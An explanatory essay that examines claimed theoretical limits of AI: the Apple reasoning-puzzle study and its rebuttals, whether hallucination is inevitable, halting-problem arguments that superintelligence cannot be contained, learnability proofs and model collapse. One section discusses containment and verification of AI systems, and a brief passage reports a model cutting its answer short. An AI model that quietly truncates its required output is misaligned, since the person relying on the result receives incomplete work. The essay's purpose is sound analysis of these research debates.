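VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* quotes a widely shared claim by the software entrepreneur Ruben Hassid that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all". The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered the study, and Sikka and Sikka cite it in *Hallucination Stations*.

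The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a more careful case in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*. He connects the results to an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise to cases like those in their training data but tend to break down on others. On this view, a model that solves the Tower of Hanoi with four disks may seem to have learned a general method when it has not. A conventional program solved the puzzle in 1957, and first-year students routinely write such programs. Marcus concludes more generally that language models are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms". He thinks models like Claude or o3 are very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence.

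The supplied algorithm is the best evidence for this reading. Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author of the Apple study, told Marcus that the team was not holding models to a standard that people would also fail. He argued that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent" because they could not follow the steps they were given. Marcus concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replies that people invented computers to do such tasks reliably and that failure is less excusable in a machine with gigabytes of memory.

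### Room for the answer

Critics soon objected that the models had run out of tokens. Opus and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that a solution for $N$ disks takes about $5(2^N-1)^2$ tokens, which would put the limit at seven or eight disks. But the answer is a single list of moves, so its length grows in proportion to $2^N - 1$, not its square. Their formula gives 325,125 tokens for eight disks, but a list of 255 moves at five tokens each takes 1,275. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeats the quadratic estimate.

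Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, use the right kind of formula, which assigns a fixed number of tokens to each move. At eight tokens per move, they find that a complete list of moves for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit. Apple's prompt also told models to include the complete list whenever they considered a solution in their traces. If a model writes the list once in its trace and once in its answer, 12 disks would also exceed the limit, but eight disks would take only about 4,000 tokens.

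The objection therefore holds for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed sizes above 12 disks from a revised version of the paper, but it does not explain the collapse at eight disks. They also point out that in ten-disk attempts the first illegal move typically came within the first 100 or so moves, long before a model could run out of output tokens.

Answer length may still have affected what the models tried to do. Opus and Lawsen cite a replication in which a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This could explain why token use fell on the largest puzzles, a drop the Apple team had interpreted as a limit on reasoning.

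Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed from about eight disks, so answer length was not the only difficulty. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four disks and often moving back and forth without end. Meyerson and colleagues later solved the puzzle with 20 disks by choosing every move by vote, but they gave the model the strategy.

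### Small errors in a long list

A small, constant error rate would also produce a sudden collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it squares the probability of getting them all right. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks in 18.2% of its attempts. If errors are independent, that corresponds to about one error in 150 moves, and the same rate would give these results at other sizes:

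| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

On a chart, this looks like an ability that disappears between seven and ten disks, although the model would be equally accurate on every move. Khan and colleagues criticise the Apple team for not comparing its results with such a baseline.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that randomness is not the main cause, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when it always chose the most probable token. This test is weaker than it looks, because a model run this way gives nearly the same answer every time, so 25 attempts amount to about one. If the usual success rate is 18%, that one attempt will probably fail. The most probable token can also be wrong, so removing the randomness does not remove the errors.

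*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a better test, which asked models for the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk solution and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised list would be useless. Accuracy fell sharply as $c$ grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. This is evidence against the models having recited solutions from their training data, though it does not show that they follow an algorithm as a program does.

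A constant error rate does not explain every failure. In some attempts at 12 disks, models made their first mistake before move 50, although they got past move 100 with 10 disks. The error rate may rise when a model faces a very long list of moves and skips some of its working. *LEAD* (2026) studies such failures in more detail by giving models the optimal strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping and requiring them to write the new position after every move. Researchers can then tell whether a model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but recorded the new position incorrectly.

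The theory of accumulating errors also makes it less surprising that supplying the algorithm did not help, since a model that already knows the method but slips while carrying it out gains little from reading it again. The Apple team repeated the test on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle models are less likely to know how to solve, and again saw no benefit. But the pseudocode they supplied for that puzzle is a trial-and-error search, which tries every legal move and backs up when stuck, with no rule for choosing the right move. Following it could therefore take far more than the 24 steps of the solution.

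### Crossings that nobody could make

The objection about River Crossing is correct. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, but the original study counted models as failing for not solving cases with six or more. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from the revised version. They describe the change as a shift in the "puzzle dynamics" at six pairs, where the boat has to hold four, and say their main finding stands because most models already failed at three pairs.

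That defence is reasonable, though limited. Three pairs can cross in 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error at about move 4, too early for a token limit or a slow accumulation of errors to explain it well. The paper also reproduces a trace from a puzzle with only two pairs, in which Claude rejected three legal continuations as violations and then accepted a move that broke the rule. This seems to be a real failure to apply a simple constraint, and the replies weaken this part of the study least.

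Newer models soon did better, however. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, where most of the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. It also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which is less impressive than it sounds because the same simple pattern works for any number of pairs. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, probably because few sequences of moves work there.

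### Programs instead of lists of moves

Opus and Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Opus and Lawsen acknowledge that they ran too few trials for firm statistics. Listing every move would have taken about 262,000 tokens, at eight tokens per move. The test shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out, which is what the Apple team had tested.

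The comment's "C. Opus" is Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, and Alex Lawsen worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The Decoder reports that Lawsen had meant the comment as a joke, that it was full of errors, and that he was surprised how many people took it seriously. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used this against the critics and wrote that Apple's conclusion "still looks to be basically correct". The comment was still right about the impossible crossings. Its statement that River Crossing is NP-hard is wrong, at least for Apple's version, because boats for two or three allow only a few solvable cases and the simple pattern works for larger boats.

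Khan and colleagues at Pfizer argue that the models lacked the means to act, which they call an "agentic gap". Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and a boat for three, and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, it solved that case by searching through the possible arrangements. With 20 pairs and a boat for four, its first plan was wrong, but it found the failure by simulating the plan and switched to moving people in pairs. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also had Python but submitted an invalid solution without detecting the error. This evidence comes from a few conversations, not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a tool helps most when the model uses it to check its own plan.

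*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025) describes a broader rerun of Apple's puzzles, in which reasoning and non-reasoning models both had a Python interpreter and a scratchpad. With these tools, the reasoning models did better than the others across a range of puzzle sizes, according to the abstract. Apple's three-way pattern, in which reasoning traces helped only at medium sizes, is therefore partly a result of testing models without tools.

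Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study how models reason, not whether they can get the answer. They compare giving a model tools to letting a student use integration software in a mathematics exam. That justifies the design, but it also means that we can infer little from the results about systems that can run code. They also ask how a model that cannot reliably carry out steps by itself could write complex code. In the tests that asked for programs, models wrote correct code for these puzzles even though they could not carry out the same procedures by themselves.

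### What the puzzles measured

The study measured how reliably some early-2025 models could write out a long procedure, or search a small set of possibilities, using only their own text. It did not test what a transformer could represent or learn with different training, or show that the collapse points are permanent. Planning tests on newer models suggest they are not. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' problems without tools, although their version of Blocks World does not limit the number of stacks.

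The number of disks is also a misleading measure of progress. To solve the ten-disk puzzle half the time, a model must average no more than about one error in 1,500 moves, a tenth of the rate that DeepSeek-R1's result implies. Each further disk requires halving the error rate, so a model that became ten times more reliable at each move would get only about three disks further before its accuracy collapsed.

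## Uncomputability and the claim that hallucination is inevitable

Better training or a tool could fix the failures in the Apple study, but neither would help with a problem that no program can solve. Some people cite such problems to argue that language models will always hallucinate, meaning they will produce plausible falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) recounts how lawyers had to pay $5,000 for citing court cases that did not exist. Others cite unsolvable problems to argue that nobody can ever guarantee the safety of an advanced AI.

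### An answer key that defeats every model

Most of these arguments use diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor introduced in 1891 to prove that no list can contain every real number. Suppose four models each answer four questions with a number.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **7** | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Model B | 7 | **3** | 5 | 0 |
| Model C | 4 | 3 | **8** | 1 |
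| Model D | 7 | 2 | 5 | **6** |
| Answer key | 8 | 4 | 9 | 7 |

Each answer in the key is the diagonal number for that question plus 1, so model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2, and so on. With infinitely many models and questions, every model on the list is wrong at least once. Every model is wrong infinitely often if the answer to question $n$ is one more than the largest answer that the first $n$ models gave to it. The key in the table also fits this rule, so model A is wrong on every question and model B on every question from the second onwards.

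*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses diagonalisation to prove that for every language model there is a computable function that the model never fully learns, however many examples it trains on. The proof uses a table with a separate row for the model at each stage of its training, and constructs a function that differs from every row. This is like a game in which the model sees the start of a sequence and predicts the next number, and an opponent who can read its program then picks a different one. More examples don't help, because the opponent still chooses after the model predicts.

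The proof constructs a function that a particular model gets wrong, and the construction depends on that model. Since the function is computable, some other program gets every answer right, and that program also counts as a language model under the theorem's definition.

### A pocket calculator hallucinates

Under the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input. A pocket calculator with eight digits therefore hallucinates, because it cannot display 9,999,999,800,000,001, the product of 99,999,999 and itself. Displaying "Error" would not help, since the definition allows only one correct output for each input. Web Directions gives the example of the Ackermann function, which is computable but grows so fast that its value at (4, 2) has 19,729 digits. (Sikka and Sikka use the word more widely still, for correct answers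 reached by accident.)

In their discussion, Xu and colleagues are more lenient about "I don't know", and accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they argue that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world", meaning under some assignment of right answers to questions. If a model has never seen 3 + 8 and answers 11, it hallucinates in a formal world where the right answer is 12, even though 11 is correct in the real world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to the claim that real models must hallucinate. A program that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates.

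Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because the formal world is part of it. This doesn't follow, since nobody chooses the real world's right answers after reading a model's program. The conclusion holds for a model that must answer yes or no to every instance of an undecidable problem. One of their examples is deciding whether one statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, follows from another.

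They also exclude models that get information about the right answers from a source other than training examples, such as a database, search engine or calculator. They write that their main theorem is "inapplicable" to these models. Web Directions infers that tools and code execution put the whole modern stack outside the theorem's scope, which goes slightly too far. A model with a Python interpreter is still a program, so an opponent who can choose which answers count as correct can still defeat it. A tool helps when it supplies the right answers or a way to compute them, as a calculator does for 3 + 8.

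### Infinitely many errors, very rarely

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs whatever its training. They also prove a stronger version, in which every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs under the same answer key. No program can compute this key, because a program that did would be a model that gets everything right. But they point out that an infinite set of inputs can have an arbitrarily small total probability.

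Suppose a user's question has a 1% chance of ending after each word. The average question is then 100 words long, and the chance that a question is longer than $n$ words is $0.99^n$. Suppose also a model is right on every question up to some length and wrong on every longer one.

| Longest questions the model gets right | Chance that it gets the next question wrong |
|---|---|
| 100 words | 37% |
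| 500 words | 0.66% |
| 1,000 words | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2,000 words | 1 in 540 million |

In every row, the model is wrong on infinitely many questions, but its error rate depends on how quickly long questions become rare. If the chance of a question exceeding $n$ words were $100/n$ instead, a model with a limit of 2,000 words would fail 5% of the time, and reducing that to one error in 540 million would require a limit of 54 billion words.

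Suzuki and colleagues prove that a method that memorises every training example can make the probability of error arbitrarily small, given enough correct examples, whatever the right answers are. If long questions are rare, a large enough sample includes nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask. But with an alphabet of 27 symbols, and more than 99.5% of questions no longer than 20 characters, their formula gives about $10^{34}$ examples for an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence. They also show that any method that assumes nothing about language needs exponentially large samples.

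Diagonalisation cannot explain why a chatbot invents a court case, because the argument applies equally to a system that almost never makes a mistake. The theorem also doesn't show that developers can make hallucinations rare in practice.

### Rare facts and rewarded guesses

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, give a statistical explanation of hallucination. It starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text and becomes what developers call a base model. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays follow none, so the model can reliably give a person's birthday only if it appeared in that text.

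Suppose the training text mentions Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. The singleton rate is the share of mentions that are the only one for that person, which here is two out of ten, or 20%. Alan Turing showed that this rate is a good estimate of the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new. A base model learns from text that usually gives a date rather than "I don't know", so it will also give dates for people it has never read about, and these will almost always be wrong.

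For arbitrary facts like these, the theorem puts the model's error rate, with at least 99% probability, at no less than

$$\text{singleton rate} \;-\; \frac{2}{E} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

where $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is roughly how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. For a calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion examples and about 8% with a million.

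This account predicts that a base model will rarely misspell a word or get Einstein's birthday wrong, but will often invent birthdays for obscure people. The diagonal argument applies to every program alike and doesn't predict how often a model will err or on which topics. Under the statistical bound, a model can also avoid these errors if $\delta$ is large, which means that it no longer imitates its training text so closely. Later training can do this by teaching the model to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as "inevitable only for base models". A model can abstain on computationally hard questions too. For example, "I don't know" is a valid answer to a request to decrypt a message without the key.

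They argue that hallucination persists after pretraining mainly because of the tests developers use. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that abstains gets nothing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row adds a score that deducts a point for each wrong answer.

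| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

If only right answers count, o4-mini is slightly better, although it is wrong nearly three times as often. Kalai and colleagues suggest that each test should state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, so guessing pays only if the model is more than 90% sure. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

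The proof that guessing maximises the usual scores is easy, but showing that this is the main reason hallucinations persist is harder. The comparison of the two models makes it plausible that developers can reduce hallucinations, although the newer model was still wrong on a quarter of the questions. A version of the paper appeared in Nature in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

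OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception and answers, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." Many reports gave the opposite impression. Computerworld's headline was "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws", according to Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*. Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) and The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* repeated the claim. The library guide also tells students that hallucinations are inevitable, citing Kalai and colleagues.

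OpenAI also wrote that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Readers can easily mistake this for a claim that models must state falsehoods.

The computability argument has spread similarly. Suzuki and colleagues cite Wikipedia and a Nature news feature, *AI hallucinations can’t be stopped* (2025), as sources that present it as a fundamental limit. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls hallucination an innate limitation rooted in computability but also recommends external aids to reduce it.

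### The halting problem and AI safety

The proof that the halting problem is undecidable is also a diagonal argument. Suppose a program could always determine whether any given program would halt. Someone could use it to write a second program, which reads a program's text, checks whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would halt exactly when it didn't, so the first program can't exist.

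In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to other properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the halting problem to argue that no algorithm can guarantee the containment of an AI far more capable than any human. The paper describes a program, HaltHarm, that runs any program it receives and then harms people. HaltHarm does harm only if the other program halts, so even with a perfect definition of harm, an algorithm that could always predict harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The conclusion about containment also rests on the assumption that a superintelligence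 must be able to run any program on any input.

Many press reports presented *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, published in a journal in 2021, as proof that people cannot design complex AI without unintended consequences. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk disagreed in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No algorithm can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program.

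Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and harms people if it finds one. For more than 350 years, nobody could have proved that program harmless. It became easy once Andrew Wiles proved the theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers". A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general, and when the paper appeared, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines, with a proof checked in Coq, a proof assistant.

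CSER's distinction between all programs and one program is not quite enough, because HaltHarm is one program. It is easy to prove that HaltHarm can do harm, but no algorithm can tell for every input whether it will. So CSER's other point, that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, is essential. This was easier to imagine in 2021 than now, when AI agents routinely write and run code. But engineers can give each program a time limit, which guarantees that it stops, and restrict what it can access.

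Like a language model, a safety checker can abstain. The halting theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is always right, but not one that rejects every program it cannot prove safe. Linux uses such a checker, called a verifier, for small programs that run inside its core. However, the verifier also rejects some harmless programs.

### Models that nobody designed for verification

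Proofs about software are much easier when engineers write the software with proof in mind. The best-known verified operating system core, seL4, has about 8,700 lines of code, and its original proof took about 200,000 lines. A language model consists of billions of numbers set during training, and nobody knows the purpose of most of them. There is also no formal definition of harm to check the model against, although Alfonseca and colleagues assumed one for the sake of argument.

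A single forward pass always halts, and there are finitely many prompts of any given length, so the halting problem is not what makes a forward pass hard to verify. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to test. In 2017, researchers proved safety properties of neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but each network had only 300 units. The obstacle for large models is practical, and no theorem shows that it is permanent or that anyone will overcome it. CSER warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

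*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) derives from Rice's theorem that any non-trivial alignment property of a "Turing-complete AGI" is undecidable. Alignment here means that the AI does what people intend, and a Turing-complete system can run any program given enough time and memory. But whether one particular AI has a given property is a single question with a fixed answer, so it cannot be undecidable in Rice's sense, although the answer may be very hard to find.

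The paper also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that in any suitable formal framework, some true safety properties are unprovable. These need not include the properties engineers care about.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more careful, and allows that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restrictions. It cites a proof that checking whether an alignment property holds for every input is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which have no loops, and undecidable for Turing-complete systems. It also notes that checking a system against rules about its behaviour over time is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, and engineers routinely run such checks on hardware designs.

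*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide alignment for arbitrary systems, and proposes a special case in which halting is decidable. If a system always halts, testers can run it to see what it does on a given input. But even among programs that always halt, no algorithm can tell in general whether a program would ever produce a forbidden output.

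The October 2026 Russian article that miscounted the travelling salesman's routes claimed in its headline that mathematics had proved absolutely safe AI impossible. If "absolutely safe" means that one procedure could correctly judge the safety of every possible program, Rice proved in 1953 that no such procedure exists. His theorem applies equally to train-scheduling software, but engineers have formally verified some of those programs.

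## Proofs that human-level AI cannot be learned

Rice's theorem concerns programs that already exist. Some sceptics have instead tried to prove that training can never produce a program with human-level abilities, or that an AI cannot improve itself by training on its own output. These claims are about what can be learned, so they are compatible with a human-level program existing.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

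Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues give the best-known proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They wanted to refute the claim that machine learning will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and soon. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle, but they ask whether an engineer could find one by learning from examples of human behaviour.

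They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free data and free use of any machine learning method, present or future. A situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits, and a behaviour is a string from a finite set $B$. For each situation, $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that a human might show, so a random guess is human-like with probability $|B_s|/|B|$. Dr. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution $D$ and has to produce a program $A$, no longer than a limit $K$, such that

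$$\Pr_{s \sim D}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

The method only has to succeed with probability $\delta(n)$. Both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can be tiny, but they must shrink no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. With $d = 2$ and situations of 1,000 bits, Dr. Ingenia could meet these requirements by succeeding once in a million attempts, with a program that beats guessing by one in a million. Van Rooij and colleagues chose such weak requirements so that a proof of hardness would apply all the more to real engineers.

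### The Ingenia theorem

According to the Ingenia theorem, no method solves this problem in polynomial time. The proof relies on a 2022 result by the complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara about a task that van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of $n$-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and a size limit $k$. Either some fast program of size at most $k$ predicts every label, or no program of that size, however slow, is right with probability above $1/2 + 2^{-n^c}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The task is to determine which is true, and this is NP-hard even though the two cases are far apart.

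A fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem would make it easy to tell whether some program labels the strings perfectly or every program scores about 50%. One could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method many times, and test each resulting program on fresh examples. If a perfect program exists, some runs will produce a program that beats guessing; otherwise, none will. Even if only one run in 100 succeeds, 1,000 runs will almost certainly include a success, and a million fresh examples are enough to distinguish 51% from 50%.

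Because this procedure uses random samples, the theorem needs a slightly stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, namely that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems, even if they are allowed a small chance of error. Guerzhoy lists both conjectures as usual assumptions in arguments about learnability, and most theorists believe both.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a coherent part of one, such as language or perception. They call current systems "decoys" and think a system seems human-like only if the tests are not demanding enough. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to build and join the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole. Much of their concern is for cognitive science, where they think treating AI systems as models of the mind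 gives researchers a distorted picture of it.

The argument against the inevitability of AGI is that a search is bound to succeed only if someone has a fast procedure that provably finds the object, and nobody has one for AGI. But people can have good reasons to expect success without a guarantee. William Cook's group found the shortest tour of 81,998 bars without a proof that its method would do so in a reasonable time.

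### Two meanings of $D$

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the theorem is about something other than human behaviour. His rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. In the paper's informal argument, $D$ is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, $D$ can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The proof therefore establishes that

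$$\forall \text{ fast methods } M \;\; \exists D : \; M \text{ fails on } D$$

whereas the conclusion about AGI needs

$$\forall \text{ fast methods } M : \; M \text{ fails on } D_{\text{human}}$$

Theorists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that no fast method can learn everything that is easy to compute, if standard conjectures hold. This doesn't show that human behaviour is among the things that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy compares concluding that it is to calling a particular logical formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete in general, when the formula is easy if every clause has only two variables.

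To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With photographs as the situations and labels as the behaviours, the same proof would imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. One could object that success on a fixed collection cannot contradict an asymptotic theorem. Guerzhoy's other example avoids this objection. Learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale is easy for images of any size.

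Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves mostly follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learning method can exploit such regularities through its inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs because they detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image. AlphaFold similarly exploited the regularities of natural proteins.

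Van Rooij and colleagues say their idealisations give a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task easier in some ways, such as providing perfect data, but may have made it harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution. The result is therefore not a lower bound on learning from human data.

The theorem's standard is only to match human behaviour slightly more often than guessing does. Language models predict human text far better than chance, and the best ones get nearly all the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam right, which is a problem for van Rooij and colleagues' claim that AI systems produced in practice fail to meet even this standard. They also expect AI systems to be wrong in exponentially many situations, but, as with hallucination, errors can be rare even when a huge number of them are possible.

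According to Guerzhoy, Iris van Rooij has replied by implying that it matters that the proof covers only distributions a fast program can sample. This restriction excludes some strange cases, and human behaviour satisfies it if human thinking is a fast computation. But the brightness task also satisfies it, and that task is easy to learn. The reply shows that human behaviour belongs to a class with some members that are hard to learn, but not that it is one of them. Van Rooij and Guest still list "AI systems cannot scale" among the things researchers should realise.

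A better defence would be to look for hard cases within human behaviour. With pen and paper, people can follow almost any algorithm, including one that scrambles a message so thoroughly that nobody could learn to predict the result. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps people write down, as it did for parity and multiplication. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret random key, no person could predict the result either, so a machine's failure would not be interesting. The training data might also contain code for the algorithm.

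### Training three nodes

A proof that learning is hard can be correct and still have little effect on practice. An older example is Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's 1988 proof that training a neural network with just three nodes is NP-complete. Two of the nodes read all $n$ inputs, and each outputs 1 if a weighted sum of them passes a threshold. The third combines their outputs. The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds reproduces every label in a given list of examples.

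Suppose that the third node outputs 1 only when the other two both do. Each of those two nodes divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary. Every example labeled 1 must be on the accepted side of both boundaries, and every example labeled 0 must be on the rejected side of at least one. If we knew which node should reject each example labeled 0, a standard method called linear programming would find suitable weights quickly. But there are $2^{100}$ ways to assign 100 of them to two nodes.

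Adding nodes removes this difficulty. When the inputs are bits, a single node can reject any one string and accept all the others. A network with one such node for each example labelled 0 therefore fits any list in which no string has both labels, although it only memorises the examples.

Engineers routinely train networks with millions or billions of weights, and these often fit the training data almost perfectly. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks could fit 50,000 training images even with randomly assigned labels. When trained on the true labels, the same kinds of network also do well on new images. These results are consistent with Blum and Rivest's theorem, which concerns exact answers for worst-case lists of examples and a tiny fixed network. Blum and Rivest noted that a more powerful network can make training easier, and recommended choosing a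 network and an input format that suit the problem.

The Ingenia theorem also limits program size, since Dr. Ingenia has to return a program no longer than $K$. When no program of size $k$ beats guessing in Perfect-vs-Chance, a much longer one still might, and a real engineer who needs a longer program can buy more memory. Removing the limit would not make everything learnable, because the conjectures behind cryptography imply that there are distributions no fast learner can learn. But showing this would take a different proof, which would also have to address human behaviour.

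### Training on one's own output

Some people expect AI to surpass humans by improving itself, with each model helping to create a better successor. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, analyses one version of this idea, in which each model learns from text that its predecessor wrote. Let $P$ be the distribution of real data, $Q_t$ the distribution that model number $t$ produces, and $\alpha_t$ the share of training signal that comes from outside. The next model trains on the mixture

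$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1 - \alpha_t)\, Q_t$$

If $\alpha_t$ is a positive constant and each model learns its mixture perfectly, the models converge to $P$. With 10% outside data, each round reduces the remaining difference from $P$ by a tenth, so 44 rounds reduce it to about 1% of its original size.

When each model trains only on the previous model's output, rare things disappear. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand of the words a model writes, and the next model trains on 1,000 of them. There is a 37% chance that this sample doesn't contain the word. A model that copies its sample closely would then never use the word, and neither would its successors.

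Averages also drift, because each round adds a random error that nothing corrects. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the typical drift after 100 rounds is 10. With 10% outside data, the typical drift never exceeds about 2.3.

Zenil's collapse results require $\alpha_t$ to shrink towards zero, and he writes that they "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse". He counts any feedback whose correctness does not depend on the model as outside signal, including simulation results or an external checker's verdict. The results therefore do not cover a model that trains on its own proofs after Lean has accepted them, even if no human writes any of its data.

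Zenil applies the theorem to AGI by assuming that a self-improving system would need less and less human or environmental input, so that $\alpha_t$ would vanish. But a system without human input can still run programs, play games or carry out experiments, all of which provide outside signal. He also argues that no perfect checker exists for open-ended subjects such as language, and that models will exploit the flaws of imperfect ones. This is a serious practical problem, but the theorem does not show that it cannot be solved.

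Models don't have to collapse even when the share of real data shrinks to zero. In Zenil's model, each generation trains on the latest model's output, and the random errors stay the same size. A research summary from IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, reports a proof and experiments with text, images and molecules in which keeping the real data as synthetic data accumulates is enough to prevent collapse.

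A simple calculation shows how keeping old data limits the error from training on synthetic data. If each round adds a synthetic batch as large as the original data and discards nothing, only 1% of the data are real after 99 rounds. But each new batch is also a smaller part of the total, so its errors matter less. If the first batch contributes a variance of 1, the next ones contribute 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the sum never exceeds 1.65. If each batch replaced the last, the variance would grow by 1 every round.

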